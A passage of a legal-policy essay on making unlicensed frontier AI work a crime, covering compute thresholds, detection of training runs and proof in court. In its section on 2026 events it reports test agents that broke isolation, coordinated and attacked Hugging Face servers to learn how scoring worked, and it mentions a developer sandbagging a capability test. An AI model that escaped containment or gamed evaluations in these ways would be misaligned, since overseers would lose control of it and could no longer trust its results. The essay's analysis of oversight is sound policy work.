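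The ruling would have to bind the government. For about a decade, the firearms bureau told makers of bump stocks, which help a rifle fire rapidly, that their products were not machine guns. In 2018 it reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in. The Supreme Court rejected the new position in 2024. Courts offer some protection in such cases. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court held that a company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river without a permit could defend itself by showing that the government's own regulations had misled it into thinking it didn't need one. But a developer should not have to wait for its trial to learn whether it can rely on official advice. An AI ruling should protect any run that stays within the plan the agency approved, and the developer should have to ask again if it raises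 its budget for reinforcement learning.

The agency may have to raise or lower the threshold, but it should do so only on a schedule. Lowering it could turn a lawful training run into a crime while the run was still in progress. The agency could avoid this by announcing changes six months ahead, putting them into effect on the same date each year, and letting each run finish under the rule in force when it started.

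### Whether a capability could define the crime

If a license requirement depended on how a model's capabilities compared with those of the most advanced models, a developer couldn't know before training whether it needed a license. The Act's stricter category uses this kind of standard. It covers models with capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to change over time. The Commission did not use capability as the trigger even for its broadest category, because it thought it infeasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose.

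The EU handles this by presuming that a model above the compute threshold has these capabilities and letting the provider argue otherwise. The provider must comply with its duties while the Commission considers the argument. An American criminal statute couldn't safely copy the presumption, because the prosecution has to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The statute would have to make the compute total itself the element, and let developers of harmless large models apply for an exemption.

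A capability therefore can't define a crime of unlicensed training, but it could define a crime of unlicensed release if the agency reduced the capability to a published test. The agency would have to specify the questions or tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computation allowed for each answer, and the score at which a developer needs a license. The inference figures in Pistillo and Villalobos show why these details matter, since the same model could fall below the score with one attempt and exceed it with a thousand. It would then be a crime to release a model without a license if the model had reached the score or the developer had not tested it. The developer would know from its own records whether it needed a license. The benchmark scores in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill came close to such a test, but the bill's frontier test was too vague to do so.

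If someone discovered a better way of prompting the model after its release, the original score would still determine whether the developer had committed a crime, and the agency could address the new danger with an order. A developer might also deliberately train its model to do badly on the test, but that is fraud, and the statute could punish it as such.

Even this version needs a compute threshold to determine who has to run the test. Without one, the duty would fall on every student who posts a model online. If the duty fell only on developers who suspected that their models were dangerous, a company could escape the law by not checking, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned.

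## Whether unlicensed AI work can be detected and proved

If a developer knowingly works without a license, the government has to detect the work. It also has to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, who did the work and, if the statute sets a compute threshold, that the training run was large enough. Evidence that serves one purpose can be useless for the other. The leak of Meta's first Llama model weights onto file-sharing networks in March 2023 was public knowledge, but nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. An electricity bill identifies the customer, but it doesn't show that the customer trained a model.

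### The physical footprint

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 100,000 of these chips would finish in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 would need more than nine months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. The larger cluster would draw about 100 megawatts, as much as some 80,000 American homes.

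Training runs need fewer chips and less power on newer hardware. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, does about 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations a second and draws about 1.4 times the power, so the 29-day run would need about 44,000 B200s and 63 megawatts. Training with 8-bit numbers, which some developers do, roughly halves both figures.

From above, a data center differs from other large buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts and doubtful for smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site full of H100s would take nine months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but one full of B200s using 8-bit numbers would take about three. Each generation of chips therefore makes a run of that size harder to detect, even if the legislature never changes the threshold.

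The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to find sites that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched harder would find more. American officials wouldn't need a warrant to look from above, because the Supreme Court let the EPA photograph a chemical plant from an airplane without one in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986).

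A photograph of a datacentre doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter could detect training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips answering customers' requests have no common rhythm. In simulations, five minutes of readings from a meter outside the operator's control were enough to detect at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise they tried hid training from most five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the computation needed by 93 to 267 percent.

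These results come from synthetic data, and other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the alarm. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so an agency that ran it daily at 200 sites could expect about 73 false alarms a year. At that rate, an alarm could justify asking a company for its records but would not prove a crime. The rhythm also doesn't show how many operations the run used. Officials would have to know about the site already and have legal authority to install the meter.

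Network traffic is another clue, because chips training one model exchange far more data with one another than chips serving separate customers. But as Kimpson and colleagues point out, measuring it means trusting equipment the operator controls.

### Cloud bills and chip records

Cloud companies know who is paying for their chips, and they bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into a number of computing operations. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring these companies to verify the identity of large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers, much as banks do.

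The conversion from chip-hours to operations depends on an assumption about how hard the chips were working. A bill for 69 million chip-hours on H100s fits a run of 10^26 operations if the chips ran at 40 percent of capacity. At 30 percent, the total is 7.5×10^25, which is below the threshold. The customer may also have used some of the hours to serve its own users rather than for training. The bill is an excellent lead, but a prosecutor would also need the customer's logs. A company that trains on its own chips gets no bill, and Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to keep similar records of their internal use.

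When they wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed one on the operators of large clusters. An export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, comes closest to such a duty. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, across all linked data centers. The rule gives suppliers a strong reason to ask who a data center's customers are, but it does not cover an American developer that rents from an American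 cloud company.

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because so few companies make the essential parts. A registry would work less well for chips already sold. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to the companies that own them. A developer needs 100,000 chips for the 29-day run, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

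So far, location checks are mostly a matter of company policy. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require AI-focused cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch's total. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and that the research center CSET estimates such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate can show that a chip has gone to Shanghai but may not distinguish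 Singapore from the Malaysian data centers across the strait, and even a perfect location check would not show what the chip was computing.

### Chips diverted to China

The United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so it has some experience tracking them. Chips should be easier to track than model weights, especially since one company sells most of them. Yet on December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied such smuggling.

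Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed one of its executives that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

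Detection was fairly quick in this case, but proof has been slow. Seventeen months after the inspection, the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". What Nvidia knew is also in dispute. Huang told senators that the company follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia. Warning letters are valuable evidence against any seller, because a company that has received one can't easily plead ignorance.

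Prosecutors have done better with cases based on paperwork, since it can be easier to prove that someone lied on a form than to prove where a chip went. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, in a scheme that used false shipping documents. Singapore has charged several people with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use their servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the most recent charges there concern 917 servers, and that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. Buyers leave records too, as Yang (2026) found in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

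Promises from buyers are a poor substitute for inspection. A January 2026 rule allowed sales of H200 chips to China if exporters certified, among other things, that their customers screened their own users. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) quotes analysts who saw "significant verification challenges" because buyers can redirect the chips once they are in China.

This record gives serious reason to doubt any law that depends on knowing where every chip is. It is less discouraging about large training runs inside the United States, because an unlicensed developer has to keep tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks, in a place where the FBI can get a search warrant and the staff can be made to testify. A smuggler only has to move some boxes across a border, after which American investigators depend on foreign governments.

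### Proving the size of a run

The best evidence of a training run is the developer's own records. Logs show when each job started, who started it, how many chips it used and how much data it processed. Developers also regularly save copies of the weights during a run in case something fails. An expert can use these records to estimate the total computation in two ways, from parameters and tokens or from chip-hours, as a developer would before the run. If both estimates are well above 10^26 operations, a jury will have little reason to doubt them.

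A developer might produce false logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check called partial re-running, in which a trusted data center repeats part of a declared run to confirm that it happened. An expert could start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training on the same data, and see whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. This check can't rule out other runs that the developer hasn't disclosed.

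For that, the same work suggests compute accounting, in which a data center's operator shows how its chips were used for most of the available time. A center with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the operator can account for 12 million, the remaining 2.4 million could have supplied at most about 3.5×10^24 operations at 40 percent of capacity. Gaps of that size every month for a year would total about 4×10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

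A prosecutor could try to prove unlicensed AI work by showing that a company used far more computing than its declared work needed. Tax prosecutors already use a similar argument. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court let the government prove tax evasion by showing that a couple's wealth had grown by more than their reported income could explain. The Court required a reliable figure for the couple's starting wealth and expected investigators to follow up the couple's reasonable explanations. An AI company might answer that it spent the computing time on failed experiments or on serving customers, and the prosecutor would have to check that explanation.

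All this depends on the records surviving. Destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to twenty years in prison, but that penalty doesn't apply to a company that never kept them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation they used. An American permit statute should require the same of every developer above its notice threshold and make failing to keep the records an offense.

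### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can see things that leave no trace outside the building, such as which model the staff are using. American law does not yet place inspectors at AI developers, but the SAFE AI Act would. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors may be slower than government inspectors to report a company that pays them.

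Inspectors mostly visit companies that officials already know about. A license can require its holder to admit inspectors, but an unlicensed company has not agreed to inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a particular violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a rule to visit every company with more than a certain number of chips.

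Employees can report work that no inspector knows about. A frontier training run involves researchers, engineers, data center staff and accountants, and some of them will know whether the company has a license. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting certain dangers and violations, but it mainly covers those whose job is to manage safety risks, so an engineer who notices that a run has passed the licensing threshold may not be protected. Confidentiality agreements and valuable company shares also give employees reasons to keep quiet.

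Congress has used money to overcome similar reluctance. Ships can dump oily waste far out at sea, where nobody is watching, so a federal statute lets courts give informants up to half of the fine. In 2013 a new engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* reported a pipe that the crew was using to get around the ship's pollution controls. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and paid $40 million, and the engineer received $1 million.

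### Spread-out, foreign and small runs

A developer can divide training among several sites. If these are large campuses joined by fast connections, each is as visible as before, and the remaining difficulty is adding up their totals. The November export rule deals with that by treating linked data centers as one.

Training spread over many small clusters is harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that this weakens inspections aimed at finding hidden sites, but that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could still work. Scattering chips doesn't reduce their total number, and more sites mean more suppliers, contracts and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about thresholds that keep falling. They expect finding hidden computing capacity to become intractable as the amount needed for a dangerous model shrinks, though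 they think control of known sites and tracking of new chips will remain workable. The power meter offers limited help because Kimpson and colleagues designed it for chips that work in step.

An American company could also train abroad. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so a permit statute would have to state clearly that it covers American companies wherever they train. Evidence is easier to get if the company rents from an American cloud provider, because a 2018 law requires such providers to hand over data they control even when they store it overseas. The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. It exempts many shipments to American-owned companies, but exporters have to report them, and an investigator could use those reports to see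 where an American developer's foreign chips were.

Foreign companies can rent chips in a third country without moving them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott refers to reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A check of the chips' location would find nothing wrong. Only the data center's customer records would reveal who was using the chips, and getting those records may require the host government's help.

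Small training runs that copy stronger models are the hardest to detect physically. A run of 10^24 operations takes 1,000 H100s about 29 days and uses roughly one megawatt, which is unremarkable for a business. The company whose model is being copied may notice, however. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a model's weights are public, the copier can run it privately, so its developer has no such evidence. A run this small would not be a crime under a threshold of 10^26 operations, so detecting it matters only if the legislature sets a much lower threshold or defines the crime by what the model can do.

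### Which acts are easiest to catch

The possible licensable acts differ greatly in how soon an outsider would notice them.

| Act | How officials would probably learn of it | Best proof |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | At once, from the download page | The files and the account that posted them |
| Selling access | Within days, from advertising | Invoices and access logs |
| Running a very large cluster | During construction, from permits, power contracts and images | Purchase records and a count of the chips |
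| Training above 10^26 operations | During the run from cloud records or staff, or later when the model goes on sale | Job logs, saved weights and chip-hours |
| Internal deployment | From an employee or an inspector | Access logs and internal messages |

A power meter might show that a site had stopped training and started running models, but not which model it was running or for whom. A developer can therefore deploy a model internally for months without any outsider noticing.

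A crime that the government rarely detects may deter nobody, which is a good objection to banning private possession of a few chips but a weaker one to licensing frontier training. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, and an agency could ask each of them every year for a signed list of its largest training runs. A company that hid an unlicensed run would then also have to lie to the agency, which is already a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison and that prosecutors know how to prove.

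Most of these companies also train models to sell them, and hiding a training run does little for a company that must reveal the model to earn money from it. When a strong new model appears, the agency can ask how much computation it took, and federal prosecutors generally have five years from the offense to bring charges.

The chance of detection also depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose fifty employees know a run is unlicensed and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If only five know, it is about 10 percent. If every report led to a conviction and a three-year sentence, the expected sentence with fifty employees would be nearly two years, compared with 110 days in the earlier example, where prosecutors caught one offender in ten. These figures are invented,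 and employees who work together and own shares in the same company don't decide independently. But a reward like the one for ships' crews would raise each person's chance of reporting, and even one report would give investigators grounds to seek a warrant for the logs.

This would do little to deter a foreign government's laboratory, whose staff need not fear imprisonment in the United States. It would also be less effective against a company that kept a model for its own use and told only a few trusted people, because no launch would expose the model.

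## Whether the licensed act matches the danger

Compute is only a proxy for danger, so a government that could define, detect and prove every training run above 10^26 operations might still imprison someone whose model would never have hurt anybody. The other candidate acts are proxies too, since most releases and most large clusters do no great harm.

### Whether a proxy can justify prison

Lawyers distinguish crimes that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, from acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them, such as selling a safe but unapproved drug. The philosopher Douglas Husak, in *Overcriminalization* (2008), argues that American law has far too many crimes of the second kind. He would let the state punish only wrongful conduct, only as much as the offender deserves, and only under laws that target a serious harm or evil and reach no further than their purpose requires.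 A developer who trained a harmless model without a license could reasonably question whether it had done anything wrong in itself.

In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the philosopher Antony Duff accepts that some people who break a safety rule are safe, such as a skilled driver who ignores the speed limit. He argues that they still act wrongly, with a kind of arrogance, because they exempt themselves from a check that everyone else accepts and expect the public to trust their own opinion of their skill. An AI company that skipped licensing would also gain time on rivals that had applied. The argument works only if the licensing system is fair, so the license has to be available to anyone who meets published requirements.

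Evasion alone can't justify a long sentence, though. Fishing without a license and hoarding plutonium without one both evade a fair system, but only the plutonium offense carries ten years in prison, because that whole class of acts is more dangerous. A legislature that wants long sentences for unlicensed AI work therefore needs evidence that its proxy identifies a dangerous class of acts.

American states punish people for driving above a fixed blood-alcohol level, even if they could still drive well. Studies support such a limit. They compared thousands of drivers who crashed with similar drivers who didn't, and found that crash risk rises with blood alcohol. There have been too few AI disasters to measure how risk changes with training compute. Even with good evidence for the limit, a first drunk-driving offense that injures nobody usually brings little or no jail time.

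### Compute as a measure of danger

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, describe three steps connecting compute to danger. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Each step is imperfect, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is weaker than any single step. Suppose, for illustration, that each quantity has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and that compute affects risk only through these steps. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

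Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude proxy should trigger only mild requirements. They want to use compute as a first filter to pick out the models that the government should examine and developers must test. They write that criminal law "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds", but they were discussing law that applies after harm has occurred, so they probably did not have in mind the crime of acting without a license. Their rule about crude proxies is a bigger obstacle to such a crime, because prison is one of the law's most severe measures. However, they accept that a stricter requirement can be reasonable if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies.

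*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with limits on a model's capabilities and limits on the estimated risk of harm. American aviation regulators use a risk limit, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that well, so the paper recommends that companies rely mainly on capability limits for now. It says compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

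A training license appears to do that, since a developer above the threshold may not start without one. The conflict is smaller if compute determines only who must apply and officials decide the application on other grounds. Officials can't test a model before it is trained, but Koessler and colleagues accept that compute can trigger precautions such as better security. Their position is therefore compatible with a training license that any developer can get by protecting its weights and planning its tests, but not with refusing a license just because the run is large.

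In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues against using a compute threshold even as a first filter, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. Governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26. Some harms, such as leaking private details from the training data, get worse with size even in models far below either threshold.

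Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon's model with 180 billion. The two models were closer in training compute than in parameters, because Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training Llama took 7.2×10^23 operations and training Falcon took 3.8×10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold error is still serious, given that the European and American thresholds are only tenfold apart.

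Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This approach might help a regulator choose which companies to inspect, but as the definition of a crime it has the same notice problem as any definition that depends on rivals' models.

The case for a fixed threshold has weakened since 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls better algorithms the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. Computing has also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and they cited a trend in which a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the same run would cost a little over $30 million at the end of 2026, which many ordinary companies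 could afford.

### How soon open models catch up

A license can delay a dangerous ability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not shrunk steadily.

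Open models have lagged further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, and hacking worries governments more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

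The length of the lag depends on the test. The US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as a closed model from February but only as good overall as one from December. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large April jumps of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If a license kept a dangerous closed model off the market, software companies might therefore have three to seven months to fix their weaknesses before a similar model became free to download. That is worth having, but the 2024 Senate bill S. 5616 would have allowed 90 days for a normal review, almost as long as Kimi's lag. An American company that waited 90 days could end up launching alongside a free Chinese model of similar ability. The delay might also slow the followers, if they train on the answers of American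 models.

Training compute also doesn't reflect how a developer releases its model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. A company that hosts its model can at least block such requests, so two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

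### Three events from 2026

Three recent events show how the candidate acts would work in practice.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR with help from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. They already had a way to work out the codes, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*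 (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

A release license would not have covered any of this. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), was "never intended for public release". A license for internal deployment that exempted testing would not have covered it either, because the agents were being tested.

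The trouble had begun during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12 and the first unauthorized internet access to May 26. A training license would have applied then if the run was above the threshold. OpenAI describes the prototype only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack. If the two were that close in size, training compute would have been a poor guide to which was more dangerous. OpenAI also found that the incident was driven mainly by agents that used an enormous amount of computation to reason about their tasks. That computation does not count toward a training threshold.

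OpenAI would surely have held a training license, so it would not have committed the crime of training without one. A license condition requiring it to keep the agents contained and to stop the tests if they got out could have helped. But a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that any one person knowingly broke that condition. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand that agents had built a message board.

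Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI says that in another case, the testing company Irregular misconfigured an evaluation and gave models access to the public internet.

The second event came in early November, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an index of general ability, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Publishing weights is the kind of act a release license covers.

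A training threshold of 10^26 operations might well have missed Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). By the usual formula, pre-training it would take 10^26 operations only if the developer used about 160 trillion tokens. With 50 trillion tokens, pre-training would take about 3.1×10^25 operations, and the later reinforcement learning would have to use more than twice that for the total to reach the threshold.

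Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights, a precaution that a licensing agency might have demanded. An agency would also have wanted to know how easily someone could restore that ability with further training.

The third event concerns an ability discovered only after training. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it advertised "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. If a law counted only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended, the two models would have the same total. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work.

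In late October, eleven weeks after GLM-5.3's launch, Epoch AI reported that the model could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An official who licensed the original training run could not have tested for this ability, and one reviewing the release could have done so only if they had thought of the test.

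The table assumes that each developer was subject to the law in question.

| Licensed act | Break-in at Hugging Face | Publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 operations | Perhaps | Doubtful | Unclear, and too early to test |
| Release to outsiders | No | Yes | Yes, if examiners thought of the test |
| Internal deployment | No, if testing is exempt | No | No |
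| Operating as a large developer | Yes, through a rule on containment | Yes, through a rule on publishing | Yes, through a duty to keep testing |
| Holding a large cluster | Only through conditions on its use | Only through conditions on its use | Only through conditions on its use |
| Disobeying an order | Only once officials knew | Only if the order came first | Too late once the weights were public |

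A developer license matches the danger best because its conditions can cover anything the company does. But only companies above a certain size would need one, so a small company could publish a dangerous model without a license. American law would also have been hard to enforce against Moonshot or Z.ai, whichever act Congress chose to license.

### Punishing harmless work and missing dangerous work

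A fixed threshold will cover more and more harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. By then, many models above either line will probably be routine products well behind the frontier.

When a threshold covers harmless models, their developers lose only time and money if they apply for a license, and they risk prison only if they knowingly don't. The harm an overbroad threshold does therefore depends largely on the license. If the agency grants it within two weeks to anyone with adequate security, covering a harmless model does little damage, and a company that evades the system has a poor excuse. If approval takes six months and officials can refuse without giving reasons, the same threshold does far more damage, and Duff's argument about fairness loses its force.

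A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models. Under the 2028 projection, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would add 84 models, about doubling the total. An agency could easily handle 84 more notices, but it is harder to justify putting the developers of 84 more models at risk of prison because a few of those models might be dangerous. A separate, lower threshold for notice would cover the additional models without extending the criminal penalty to them. This follows Heim and Koessler's advice that a stricter requirement should have a higher threshold.

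A release license would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, however low its threshold or long its prison sentences, because nobody released the prototype. Covering that kind of case requires regulating something else the developer does. Even without the counting loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos described, a perfectly accurate compute total would not show whether a company had properly isolated the machines on which it tests its models.

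### Where fines and license conditions work better

Husak argues that criminal law should go no further than necessary. A civil penalty is usually enough for careless mistakes, such as late notices, honest miscounts and badly isolated tests. The government can win one by showing that a violation more likely than not occurred, and a statute can impose one without proof that anybody knew of the violation.

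Punishing failures of containment calls for particular restraint, because the public needs companies to run dangerous tests and report what goes wrong. METR wrote that, while drafting its report on OpenAI, it was conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents. The threat of prison would discourage them much more. In aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA program within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. An AI statute could likewise reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reported an escape, and reserve prison for those who hid one or knowingly left the escaped agents running.

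License conditions are the better way to handle abilities that people discover only after a model's launch. The agency could require a developer to keep testing its model after launch, report new dangers within days and restrict access if necessary. A developer can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, though, so for open-weight models the important decision comes before publication.

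The case for prison is strongest when someone knowingly publishes the weights of a covered model without a license or after being refused one. This crime depends less on compute than unlicensed training does, because officials can test the finished model before deciding whether to license its release. The publisher also has plenty of time to apply, and a fine cannot undo the release. The case is still subject to the objection that publishing weights is speech.

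Unlicensed training is harder to judge when the finished model proves harmless and the developer kept it secure. A civil fine of several times the cost of the training run would deter most established companies, and the developer's records would show that cost. The fine would be less of a deterrent to a startup that expects either to become enormously valuable or to go bankrupt, because a bankrupt company pays little of its fine. Its founders might worry more about prison, because they would have to serve the sentence themselves.
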